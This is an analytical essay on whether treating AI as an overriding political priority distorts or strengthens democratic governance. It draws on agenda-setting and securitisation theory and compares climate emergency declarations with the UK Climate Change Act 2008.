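# Does treating AI as an overriding priority distort or strengthen its democratic governance?

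## What it means to put AI above other political issues

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, public agencies, technical standards and company commitments that steer how people build and use AI. It competes with health care, housing, defence and other policy fields for legislators' time and voters' interest. Since 2023 some politicians, researchers and campaigners have argued that AI is an overriding priority, which should come before other public matters. Some of them fear that people will lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Others fear that China will build it first, or that most people will lose their jobs to AI. Some of those who want to put AI first want companies to build it faster.

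Democratic governance includes elections, but also the hearings, bargaining, court review and slow trade-offs between goals that come before a rule binds anyone. Putting one issue first could damage that process by crowding out other issues or giving officials an excuse to skip steps. It could also help, because legislators often ignore technical problems until something goes wrong, and public pressure is one of the few things that gets them to act. The effect depends a lot on what people mean by priority, and they mean at least three different things.

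### Three claims inside one phrase

The mildest version is the ranking claim, which holds that AI is the most important issue and that ordinary democratic procedure should handle it. For decades the polling firm Gallup has asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Someone who answers "artificial intelligence", votes for the candidate with the better AI plan and then waits for Congress to pass a bill is making only the ranking claim.

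The trumping claim goes further, holding that AI policy should prevail where it conflicts with other goals or rights. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. It did so in part by sparing such projects full environmental review, which put AI construction ahead of environmental protection. People who want to restrict AI can make the same claim, for example by arguing for a cap on the size of training runs however much it slows economic growth or limits freedom of research.

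The exception claim is that AI justifies leaving ordinary procedure altogether, for example through emergency powers. Trump came close to a pure case in January 2025, when he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would use emergency declarations to get power plants for AI approved without years of waiting. That meant bypassing existing permitting law, whereas the July order mostly pushed agencies to use it.

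A person can accept the ranking claim and reject the exception claim. A senator who believes that AI matters more than anything else Congress will deal with this decade might oppose emergency powers for that very reason. A president can issue an emergency order in an afternoon and a successor can revoke it just as quickly, so a rule that has to last thirty years is better off as a statute that both parties helped write. Emergency powers also give a few officials control over the technology, which is one of the dangers if AI is as powerful as the senator thinks.

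People can also make one of these claims without another. A governor who declares an emergency after a hurricane makes an exception claim about hurricanes, but may never have considered them the top political issue. The right to a fair trial overrides most policy goals that conflict with it, yet hardly anyone tells a pollster that fair trials are the country's most important problem. So evidence for one claim doesn't carry over to the others, and a poll in which many people rank AI first is very weak evidence of how many of them would accept rule by decree to deal with it.

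Even the claim that AI ranks above other issues is somewhat ambiguous. Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue is on people's minds or affects their vote, as distinct from what they want done about it. Gallup's "most important problem" question is a common measure of salience, but it mixes how much people care about an issue with how badly they think it is going. Someone may care enormously about national defence and never name it, because the army seems fine. A rise in the number of people who name AI could therefore mean that they have come to care more, or that they already cared and now think things are going wrong.

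### How an issue reaches the agenda

Governments always have more problems than they have the attention and resources to deal with, so only some reach the agenda, as Signé (2026) notes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, and some of the policies that get that far never become law. Three bodies of work dominate the study of how issues get through this process, which is called agenda-setting.

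For the founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed only 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, all of whom had not definitely decided how to vote. They asked each voter which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's campaign news. The correlation between the emphasis on issues in major news items and the voters' own priorities was 0.967, and for minor items it was 0.979, where 1 would be a perfect match.

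McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters were picking up the themes of the candidate they leaned towards. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own side. McCombs and Shaw took this as support for the political scientist Bernard Cohen's view that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

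Those correlations are very high, but there are reasons to be careful with them. The coverage counts list only five named issues, and a very high correlation is not hard to get with so few points. Editors may also follow voters, or both may follow events. In 1968 the Vietnam War and urban unrest would have been on people's minds whatever the Durham papers printed. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove the effect. Still, the idea launched a literature in both communications and political science, which Baumgartner, Bevan and Sebők (2026) review in *Agenda-setting studies in public policy*. In the 1968 coverage, campaign events and campaign analysis made up about 47% of the major items, and actual issues about 37%. Heavy coverage of a political fight over AI could likewise contain rather little about AI.

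Public attention also differs from legislators' attention. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, note that media scholars have mostly studied the public's agenda while policy scholars have studied the policymakers' agenda, with too little exchange between them. The standard account of how an issue moves from talk to law is John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, based on the US federal government. Kingdon described three separate streams that run at their own speeds, rejecting the idea of a sequence in which officials spot a problem, civil servants draw up options and a minister picks the best one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) lay out the three streams in *Multiple streams analysis*.

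In the problem stream, attention shifts quickly from one worry to the next. A disaster can cause the shift, but it tends to hold attention only if it confirms something people already half believed. The policy stream moves much more slowly. Researchers, congressional staff and interest groups circulate proposals for years, softening them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to the specialists and to enough of the public. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from organised groups and, above all, changes of government. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, a policy window opens, usually briefly. Kingdon gave a large role to policy entrepreneurs, who wait with a favourite solution until a suitable problem comes along.

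Attention to an issue lasts for months, but good proposals take years to develop. When alarm about AI peaks, legislators will probably turn to an existing proposal, which may have been written for another purpose. Advocates could therefore persuade legislators to put AI first and still get the wrong law.

Kingdon's account is loose enough to fit almost any case after the fact, and a policy window is easiest to recognise once a law has passed. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis searched for English-language journal articles that cited the framework between 2014 and 2022. Of the 3,459 they found, only 334 applied it, and they repeat an earlier reviewer's complaint that scholars use the same words for different things. The streams are better used as a checklist than as a way to make predictions.

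Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain why policy barely changes for decades and then changes all at once. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) restate it in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. Congress and the president can handle only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small communities of specialists, who work in parallel on thousands of issues out of public view. A single interest that dominates one of these communities holds a policy monopoly, which it keeps partly through a favourable public image. Policy changes slowly until that image suffers and outsiders take an interest. The issue then moves up to Congress, where most of the newcomers want something different from the old arrangement.

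Framing an issue means presenting it so that one aspect of it defines the problem, and nuclear power shows how much this matters. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) contrasts the America of 1955, which expected electricity "too cheap to meter", with the America of two decades later, which thought nuclear power dangerous and somehow devious. AI can be framed in terms of danger, jobs or rivalry with China, for example, and each frame draws different people into the debate.

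Crime policy shows how fast the jump can be. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then stopped moving together, and crime policy went back to specialists. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three was the main cause, because each reinforced the others.

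### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Baumgartner and Jones built partly on *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay by the economist Anthony Downs about the sudden American enthusiasm for the environment. Downs (1972) argued that public alarm usually follows its own course, which has little to do with whether the underlying problem is getting better or worse. He called this course the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

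In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public isn't paying attention. Conditions are often at their worst at this stage. Downs gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples.

The next stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, which often follows a dramatic event such as the riots of 1965 to 1967. People are frightened and demand action, but they are also confident that enough effort will solve the problem without any deep change to society. Downs thought this confidence was particularly American.

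The public then begins to realise how hard significant progress would be. It would take money, but the greater difficulty is that the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit millions of people. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, but Americans kept buying more of them because cars also let people get around.

Intense public interest then gradually declines, in a stage that Downs thought blends almost imperceptibly into the one before. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By this time the public is usually discovering another alarming issue, which has the advantage of being new.

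In the post-problem stage, an issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals of interest. Unlike in the pre-problem stage, governments may already have created new institutions, programmes and policies while interest was high, and Downs noted that these almost always persist. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the Johnson administration set up for its War on Poverty. The office was still running programmes in 1972, after poverty had faded as a central issue. Some of them were successful, but the office had far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively.

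The office outlasted the alarm by more than a decade, but in a weaker form after each change. President Nixon tried to abolish it and failed, and in 1974 it became the Community Services Administration. President Reagan and Congress closed that agency in 1981 and turned what remained into a block grant to the states.

Downs offered the cycle as an observation, without data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested a version of it by counting the 2,071 times the US federal government started, abolished or replaced an agency between March 1933 and July 1982. Activity came in waves, with a clear peak decade in almost every policy area. For the environment, that decade held 67% of all its events. The peaks fell during the period of greatest public concern or just after it.

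Peters and Hogwood also found that activity did not fall back to its earlier level after a peak. Welfare policy had 11 events in the 1930s, 10 in the 1940s and 7 in the 1950s, then 35 in the 1960s and 25 in the following period. Across the areas where they could compare the two, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Only a handful of areas could be compared, because the data have no "before" for areas that peaked in the 1930s and no "after" for those that peaked in the 1970s. Much of the later activity consisted of replacing existing bodies with new ones, similar to what happened to the poverty office.

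They also found a gap in Downs's account, which never made clear whether the public discovers the costs before or after the government acts. The order matters because disappointment may kill a project before the government has acted, whereas afterward an agency with a budget, employees and clients will defend it. Other critics have objected that Downs used too many stages and neglected the ways attention can last, for instance when one issue becomes tied to another.

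Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these tend to share three characteristics: they hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population; the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority; and they are not exciting in themselves, or are no longer exciting, as when riots stop appearing on television.

AI only partly fits Downs's pattern. It roughly has two of the characteristics, since it benefits a very large number of users and the people it has clearly harmed so far are a minority. But it does not lack excitement, because companies keep releasing new models. If AI began to threaten most people's jobs, the harm would no longer fall on a minority, and by Downs's reasoning public attention should then last. Warnings about superintelligence are a stranger case, because Downs assumed that alarm follows suffering, and these warnings have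 come before it.

### What one issue's growth takes from the others

All of these accounts assume that attention is scarce. Suppose, for illustration, that a legislature has 120 committee days a year and AI's share rises from 10 days to 40, which cuts the time for all other issues from 110 days to 80. The table shows two ways to divide that loss. If every other issue shrinks by the same proportion, each loses about 27% of its days. If the law requires 30 days on the annual budget, the remaining issues absorb the entire loss and shrink by 37.5%.

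| Issue | Days at the start | AI grows, equal cuts | AI grows, budget protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Budget and tax | 30 | 21.8 | 30 |
| Health | 30 | 21.8 | 18.8 |
| Education | 20 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| Environment | 15 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| Justice | 15 | 10.9 | 9.4 |

Suppose that a serious bill needs 10 committee days. At the start the legislature can finish 11 bills a year: one on AI, three each on the budget and health, two on education, and one each on the environment and justice. With equal cuts it still finishes 11, four of them on AI. With the budget protected it finishes only nine, and the environment and justice get none, since 9.4 days is not enough for a bill. A cut that only reduces the work on a large issue can stop bills on a small one entirely. This is a simplified example, and real committees can finish a bill over two years, but the general point seems right.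 The damage depends less on how much time AI gains than on which issues lose it, and those will tend to be the ones with no legal protection and few vocal defenders.

The example also shows that "AI should get the next day" does not necessarily follow from "AI is the most important issue". An issue's importance depends on everything at stake, but the case for giving it another day depends on what that day would achieve. If AI's first extra 10 days produced a good law and its last 10 produced only a third round of hearings with the same witnesses, the lost environmental bill was worth more than those hearings, even to someone who ranks AI first.

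The total time available can also grow, so that no other subject has to lose any. The legislature could set up an AI committee with its own members and staff and add 30 days to the calendar. It could also pass one law that leaves the details to an agency, whose staff then work on AI all year while the committees return to other business. This is an example of what Baumgartner and Jones describe as side-by-side processing. The subjects could also overlap. If 12 of the 30 new AI days go to AI in hospitals and schools, health and education lose less time than the table shows.

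There is some historical evidence that one issue can rise without crowding out the others. Peters and Hogwood's counts add up to 344 organisational changes in the federal government in the 1960s and 509 from 1970 to mid-1982, or about 34 a year and then about 41. Changes in environmental policy, the subject Downs was writing about, doubled from 11 to 22. Over the same period, health went from 11 to 27, justice from 15 to 39 and energy from 3 to 40, while welfare and transport fell. Setting up or merging agencies is only a rough proxy for attention. *The Politics of Information* (Baumgartner and Jones, 2012), a study of post-war America, has chapters on what it calls the "Great New-Issue Expansion" and on the thickening and broadening of government.

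This kind of growth takes money and time, so the total is probably better treated as fixed over a single session and as growing over twenty years.

Citizens' capacity for worry might be limited, just as committee time is. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, concern about one threat reduces concern about others. The psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed the underlying idea in 1991, and Elke Weber later applied it to climate change. The hypothesis is about emotion, so it can be false even when the legislative calendar is full. The Covid-19 pandemic later allowed researchers to test it on a large scale.

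### When an issue becomes a matter of security

Agenda-setting theory covers the ranking claim well, but the exception claim has its own theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They treated security as something people do by speaking. Someone with some standing, such as a minister or a general, declares that something people value (the state, the nation, the natural environment) faces a threat to its existence, and that ordinary politics cannot save it in time. Buzan and colleagues called this a securitising move. It becomes securitisation only if the relevant audience accepts it, and so tolerates measures it would otherwise refuse, such as secrecy, conscription or limits on basic rights.

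They placed issues along a range. At one end, the state takes no interest in an issue. In the middle, the issue is politicised, meaning it is part of public debate and governments make decisions and spend money on it. At the far end, it is securitised. Under the ranking claim, AI should be very highly politicised, and under the exception claim, it should be securitised. The trumping claim has no obvious place on the range, because a parliament can hold a full debate and then pass, by an ordinary majority, a law that lets AI policy override everything else.

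Buzan and colleagues regarded securitisation as "a failure to deal with issues as normal politics". Even for the biggest problems, they thought the better long-run aim was usually desecuritisation, which means moving an issue from the language of threat and defence back into ordinary public argument. Once people accept that survival is at stake, those in charge face fewer constraints, opponents look reckless or disloyal, and it gets harder to ask whether the measures work. Buzan and colleagues allowed exceptions, such as a state that faces an aggressor it cannot bargain with.

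Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that securitisation theory is vague about the audience. It is often unclear who has to accept that an issue is a security threat, or how an observer would know that they had. Rita Floyd, in *The Morality of Security* (2019), challenged the theory's preference for normal politics, arguing that securitisation can be morally justified if, among other conditions, the threat is real and the response proportionate. Buzan and colleagues had deliberately set aside whether a threat is real, because they wanted to explain how issues come to be labelled as threats.

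Floyd's objection is the one that matters for AI. The preference for ordinary politics rests on its ability to notice and fix mistakes. If a threat could do irreversible harm before a legislature could act, it would be too late to fix the mistake, which is roughly the argument behind the 2023 warnings of human extinction from AI. But emergency measures can also be hard to reverse, and the officials who take them know no more about the future than anyone else. An exception for AI therefore needs evidence not only that the stakes are high, but also that the danger will arrive that quickly and that officials with emergency powers would do better than the legislature.

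### Telling distortion from strengthening

The theories above suggest judging how prioritizing AI affects democratic government by its effects on attention, institutional capacity and legitimacy.

Polls, news coverage and the legislative calendar show how much attention an issue gets. Attention is distorted when an issue loses time although it needs as much work as before, as with the environment bill in the toy legislature. A gain for AI at another issue's expense is not enough to show distortion, because AI may have been neglected and due more attention. Distortion can also happen within the subject, when one frame, such as extinction or rivalry with China, drives out every other question about AI. Attention strengthens democracy when legislators take up a problem they had ignored and voters learn what the options are rather than only becoming alarmed. Judgments by this measure will always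 be the least certain, because people will disagree about how much attention each issue needed in the first place.

Institutional capacity is easier to measure. It is the staff, money, expertise and legal powers with which public bodies make and enforce rules. The natural time to test it is Downs's limbo, after the alarm has passed. If the new body still has a budget, people who understand the technology and the power to make a company do something it doesn't want to do, giving AI priority has strengthened the state. It has distorted governance if the new agency exists mainly on paper or has grown by depleting others. If a new AI regulator hires 100 specialists and 60 of them come from the bodies that supervise medicines and banks, the government has gained only 40 specialists and weakened two other regulators.

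Legitimacy is people's acceptance that they ought to follow a rule. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, where people accept rules because they had a say in them, from output legitimacy, where they accept rules because the results are good. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from an open and accountable process of governing. A campaign in which candidates put rival AI plans to the voters adds to input legitimacy. Published evidence, open hearings and a right to challenge decisions in court add to throughput legitimacy. Output legitimacy takes longest to judge, because it depends on whether the rules prevent harm without blocking too much that is useful. Putting AI first strengthens legitimacy when it brings more people and more scrutiny into making rules that then work, and distorts it when leaders use AI's importance as a reason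 to leave people out or when the rules fail.

The hard cases will be those where these sources conflict. Suppose a president blocks the release of a dangerous AI model by emergency order, with no hearing and no vote, and it later turns out that the model would have done great harm. The order does well on output but badly on input and throughput. If, over the following year, the legislature debates the order, writes the power into a statute with limits and lets the courts review its use, most of the loss in input and throughput can be repaired. If the president instead keeps using the power on less and less dangerous models, the first order will have prevented great harm but led to a worse system.

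## Climate change as an emergency

Climate change is the nearest precedent for a campaign to put one long-term danger ahead of the rest of politics. From 2016, campaigners asked governments of every size to declare a "climate emergency", and more than two thousand did. Hardly any of these declarations gave anyone new powers, although the phrase sounds like the exception claim. Governments normally declare an emergency to do things they otherwise couldn't. In the United Kingdom, the declarations came a decade after Parliament had passed a strong climate law in the ordinary way, so their effects can be compared with those of the law.

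### How the phrase spread

In May 2016 Australian campaigners launched a petition calling on every parliament and council in the country to declare a climate emergency. The petition, still on their website, Climate Emergency Declaration, cited wartime mobilisation as proof of how fast a country can restructure its economy. Darebin, a council in Melbourne, was the first to do so, on 5 December 2016. For almost two years only a few places in Australia and North America followed.

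In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Bristol declared a climate emergency the next month, and by the spring of 2019 the protest group Extinction Rebellion and striking schoolchildren were holding large street protests in Britain. The IPCC had not called for any of this, and the word "emergency" came from campaigners. Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021) point out in *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?* that the IPCC report contains neither "climate emergency" nor "climate crisis".

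National governments then competed a little over who had been first. Scotland's First Minister declared an emergency at a party conference on 28 April 2019, the Welsh government followed a day later, and on 1 May the House of Commons approved a non-binding Labour motion. Ireland's parliament declared an emergency later that month, and some campaigners count Ireland as the first country to do so. On 5 June 2020, all but two of South Korea's local councils adopted a declaration. By the campaign's own count, 2,366 jurisdictions in 40 countries, with over a billion inhabitants, have declared an emergency. Because the count includes small parish councils alongside the European Union, it is a better measure of how far the idea spread than of how much government changed.

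In 2019 The Guardian told its journalists to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change". British newspapers used "climate emergency" about twice a month between 2006 and 2018, and 126 times a month by 2021, according to Bindman (2021), *The double-edged sword of catastrophe climate reporting*.

### What the word does to readers

The new vocabulary was based on the theory that people would respond to a stronger word. Two American experiments tested this, and neither found evidence for it.

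In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) recruited more than 2,300 people online and showed them mock tweets from the Associated Press, each with a headline, a picture and an opening line. The tweets used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and covered impacts such as wildfires, responses such as new state climate plans, or both. Participants then rated their fear and hope, their belief that people acting together could make a difference, their support for climate policies and their intention to take political action. The choice of term had no effect on any of these. The only difference was that people found news about a "climate emergency" slightly less credible and less newsworthy than the same news about "climate change".

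The subject of the story mattered more. Feldman told Grist, an environmental news site, that stories about action tended to make people hopeful, while stories about threats and political conflict could be "very immobilizing".

If Feldman and Hart split their sample evenly, about 770 people saw each term. That is enough to detect a shift of around 0.15 standard deviations most of the time, a small effect for this kind of research. They could have missed a tiny effect, but not the large one activists had hoped for.

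Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues ran a larger test, summarised for The Conversation in *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024). They randomly assigned each person in a nationally representative sample of 5,137 Americans to one of five terms: "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". "Climate change" and "global warming" produced as much concern, urgency and willingness to act as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency", and sometimes more. "Climate justice" did worst, probably because it was the least familiar. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded in much the same way. An earlier experiment in Taiwan had found that "climate crisis" backfired among conservatives, but Feldman and Hart found no such effect in the United States.

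Neither experiment can show what years of exposure do. Participants read a few tweets or answered a questionnaire within minutes, whereas a regular newspaper reader has met the phrase hundreds of times. There was also no unexposed comparison group. By 2021 "climate emergency" was 76 times more common than in 2018, so people who saw "climate change" in the experiment had already met the stronger phrase elsewhere. If it had already changed their minds, they would have given the same answers whichever tweet they saw. The experiments therefore can't show whether the phrase had no effect or had already had its effect. Long exposure might build support for action or make some people stop paying attention, as Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) noted.

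The closest thing to long-run evidence comes from Reuters Institute surveys in eight countries. More than two-thirds of respondents in every country were concerned about the effects of climate change, and the proportion hardly moved over three years. That makes a large effect in either direction less likely, but the evidence isn't strong, because the surveys began after the biggest change in wording and a flat average could hide that some people grew more worried while others gave up.

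Campaigners also aimed the word "emergency" at governments. They put most of their effort into getting councils and parliaments to commit themselves, and a government can change its plans even if the average reader feels nothing.

### Hulme's objection and the replies to it

Mike Hulme, a geographer at the University of Cambridge, opposed declaring a climate emergency before the idea had caught on. In *Against climate emergency*, Hulme (2018) responded to a British petition with just under 8,000 signatures. He complained that it relied on fear and "cliff-edge deadline-ism", which he thought was bad psychology and bad science and would not lead to effective politics. After several parliaments had declared emergencies, he made his case more fully in *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (2019), an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology.

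Hulme argued that attention is scarce, so telling people that they have only so many years left to act may concentrate their minds, but it also pushes aside problems that have no deadline. He asked why antibiotic resistance, which many health scientists consider a greater threat than climate change, was not an emergency, and why poverty was not one. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, which Hulme wrote with Asayama, Bellamy and others, adds that people may stop believing the next warning when a deadline passes without catastrophe. The Bennett School (2021), a public policy institute at Cambridge, compared this risk to crying wolf.

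Hulme's main worry was that an emergency makes policy aim at a target, which for climate became net-zero carbon emissions by a given date. But carbon is only a proxy for global temperature, which is a proxy for regional weather, which is a proxy for human well-being, and well-being depends on many other things. A government can therefore meet its carbon target and leave people worse off. His example was the carbon tax that President Macron had to abandon in France in 2018.

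Once there is only one goal, people who want to trade it off against something else look like obstacles. Hulme thought that this suppressed the bargaining through which different groups form coalitions, and that its logical end was rule by a central authority that claims to know everything. He also found it hard to see how anyone could revoke the declaration of an emergency that would last for decades. Few climate campaigners wanted to suspend democracy, but the idea had supporters, including the scientist James Lovelock, who had called for it in 2009 to fight a war on emissions.

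Hulme's remedy was to put the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, with their 169 targets, at the center of climate politics, so that people could argue openly about priorities. But a government with 169 targets can nearly always find some it is getting closer to, which makes it much harder for voters to tell whether it has failed.

The magazine printed two replies in its next issue, under the title *Climate Emergency Hazard* (2020). In one, a professor of public affairs at the University of Wisconsin–Madison accepted that declaring an emergency cuts democratic policymaking short but thought the risk worth taking. The professor argued that emissions come from every part of the economy, so decades of cuts would have to take other goals into account. Other crises would also need attention, surely including artificial intelligence. Downs's issue-attention cycle suggested that the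 public was far more likely to lose interest in climate than to become obsessed with it.

The professor's stronger argument was about delay. After thirty years of slow action, another thirty at the same pace would leave governments in 2050 deciding how to resettle millions of people, or how much sunlight to block to cool the planet, in the middle of a crisis and with little room for democracy. On this view, refusing emergency politics now would lead to a worse form of it later. Hulme's essay doesn't adequately answer this argument, though the argument depends on the declaration speeding up action.

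In the other reply, a researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supported Hulme, arguing that financial regulators were already pushing markets to cut carbon with little thought for how this would affect the poor.

Campaigners made a different defence, based on accountability. Citizens learn from a public commitment that the problem is serious, and they can quote it when the council does too little. One person interviewed by Howarth and colleagues suspected that this was why some London boroughs had refused to declare an emergency.

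### What the declaring councils did

No law defines a climate emergency declaration or attaches any power to it. Some councils worried that they might accidentally trigger emergency legislation, so they "recognised" the emergency or put the phrase in quotation marks to show that they didn't mean it in the legal sense. *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene* cites a study of 300 local declarations that found no sign of a "state of exception". Instead, the declarations signalled a change of policy and opened up more discussion with social movements and businesses. Hulme's gravest fear was that emergency talk would bring emergency rule. The evidence is fairly clear that this hasn't happened, at least in local government.

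London is the best-studied case. Between January 2019 and January 2020, 28 of its 32 boroughs declared an emergency. Howarth and colleagues interviewed 16 academics, policy staff and campaigners about why the boroughs did so and what followed. Interviewees most often cited pressure from local activists, who packed the public galleries at council meetings. Labour and Liberal Democrat boroughs also liked the chance to embarrass a Conservative national government, and some boroughs copied their neighbours. Most boroughs set a target date of 2030, twenty years before the national target, but one campaigner doubted that much thought had gone into the dates.

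Participation probably grew. Howarth and colleagues write that over half of the declaring boroughs continued to involve citizens, for example through assemblies, although their borough-by-borough list marks 14 of the 28, exactly half. That is not a high share for a policy that began with public pressure.

The same list partly supports Hulme. Only three of the 28 declarations mention adaptation, meaning preparation for the floods and heat that are coming anyway. Boroughs have real responsibilities for adaptation and would benefit from it themselves. They have much less control over their area's emissions, yet almost all of them centred their declarations on a carbon target, which drew attention away from work they were better placed to do.

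When there were about 1,700 climate emergency declarations worldwide, the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit reported that only a small proportion of the governments that made them had written an emergency plan. British councils did better, and by December 2020 campaigners had collected 178 of their action plans. Another study, cited by Howarth and colleagues, found that UK councils with declarations tended to have more ambitious or detailed plans. But a council that cares about climate change is likely to do both, so the correlation is weak evidence that declarations improved the plans. Bromley never declared an emergency, arguing that action mattered more than words, but it set a target of 2029, a year earlier than most of the boroughs that declared one.

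The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2021), at New York University, called climate emergency declarations overwhelmingly symbolic. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some councils that had declared an emergency also opposed local renewable energy projects. Campaigners estimated that 201 British areas with early targets could prevent about 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, but the estimate assumes that every council meets its target, and most had neither the money nor the powers to do so. The London declarations generally ended with a request to the government for both.

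There is least evidence on budgets and staff. Campaigners list hiring staff and consultants among the typical next steps, but don't count how many councils did so. More informative evidence came later, when opponents took control of some of the councils and looked for savings.

Reform UK, a right-wing party that campaigned to "scrap net zero", won majorities on ten English councils in May 2025. De Quay and Sethi (2026) studied nine of them in *The Reform UK party's approach to climate change and net zero*. Seven had dropped their emissions targets. Five of the nine had inherited climate emergency declarations, and three of those (Durham, Kent and Staffordshire) had rescinded them. Ending a declared emergency was therefore quite easy, contrary to what Hulme had expected, because it took only a council vote.

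Kent announced that it would save £40 million over four years by dropping its net-zero targets, but the projects it cancelled were possible future ones to which it had never allocated funding. Durham's £3 million of savings came from schemes it had not yet signed contracts for. These are only two councils, but if dropping their commitments freed so little money, the declarations can't have redirected much.

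Some of the work has survived under other names. Kent replaced its Net Zero Plan with an Energy Efficiency Plan, and de Quay and Sethi found that these councils were still working to cut emissions without giving climate change as the reason. Elsewhere, Chichester approved a new five-year emergency plan in July 2025, while Newcastle-under-Lyme revoked its declaration in July 2026 (Lepone, 2026, *Council calls off climate emergency declaration*). Writing local commitments into law would be the obvious way to make them last, but in November 2026 the Local Government Association, which represents councils, shelved its work on a statutory climate duty after opposition from Reform UK and the Conservatives (Peters, 2026, *LGA shelves statutory climate duty*).

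### The Climate Change Act 2008

The UK's main climate law also started with campaigners who thought the problem urgent, but they asked for a statute. Early in 2005 Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, drafted a bill with five-year limits on emissions. MPs from the three main parties introduced it that July, and 412 MPs eventually backed the campaign. Tony Blair's Labour government resisted. The new Conservative leader, David Cameron, took up the cause to improve his party's image, and Labour didn't want to be the only large party against it. In October 2008 the Commons passed the Act with 465 votes in favour, and only five Conservatives voted against. This history, detailed in Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025), fits Kingdon's account well because a finished proposal was ready when the politics changed.

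The Act sets a legally binding target for 2050, originally a cut of 80% from 1990 levels. Ministers must also set five-year caps on emissions, called "carbon budgets", twelve years in advance and publish plans for meeting them. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each budget and reports on progress every year. Ministers must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. Cameron had wanted the committee to have executive powers, but the government refused. Parliament thus rejected a version of the trumping claim and left the trade-offs to elected politicians. The Act also requires ministers to weigh economic circumstances and fuel poverty, among other factors, when they set a budget.

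These duties have had some force in court, whereas nobody could have taken Lambeth council to court over its declaration in the same way. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's plan for the sixth carbon budget was unlawful because it gave too little detail on how to reach the target. The government wrote another plan, which the court also ruled unlawful in May 2024.

The Act also gave ministers a simple way to respond to the alarm of 2019. Weeks after the Commons motion, Theresa May's Conservative government raised the 2050 target for cutting emissions from 80% to 100%, or net zero, by changing one figure in the Act. This was probably the most important result of that year's surge of concern in the UK, and it depended more on the 2008 Act than on the word "emergency".

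Public attention has since fallen a long way. In November 2021, during the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow, four in ten Britons named climate change or pollution among the country's most important issues, the highest figure the pollster Ipsos had ever recorded, as Morning Star reported in *Pollution and climate change jumps to become Britain's biggest concern, poll finds*. Ipsos' *Immigration remains Britain's biggest issue* (2026) put the figure at 13% in August 2026, after a rise of five points in a month. Paul's *Cop out?* (2026) reports that worries about the cost of living have taken its place among voters and many politicians. Many people still consider climate change important, even if very few put it first. When the Office for National Statistics let people choose as many issues as they liked in April 2026, 54% chose climate change and the environment.

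Parliament nevertheless passed the seventh carbon budget on 24 June 2026, a month before Ipsos recorded the 8% figure. The budget requires an emissions cut of about 87% by 2038 to 2042, in line with the Climate Change Committee's advice. The process was slow and public. ECIU's *Analysis*, a briefing from a British energy think tank, explains that the Climate Change Committee published its advice in February 2025, the government took over a year to decide, a committee of MPs held hearings, and both Houses had to vote in favour. The UK government argued for the target largely as protection against fuel price shocks, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Iran war. Parliament returned to the question because a law passed years earlier required it to, at a time when voters were not asking for it.

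An emissions budget does not allocate money, however. CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reported that the government was also cutting the energy department's capital spending to pay for defence. In October the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a "new course on energy" centred on keeping bills low, according to Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026).

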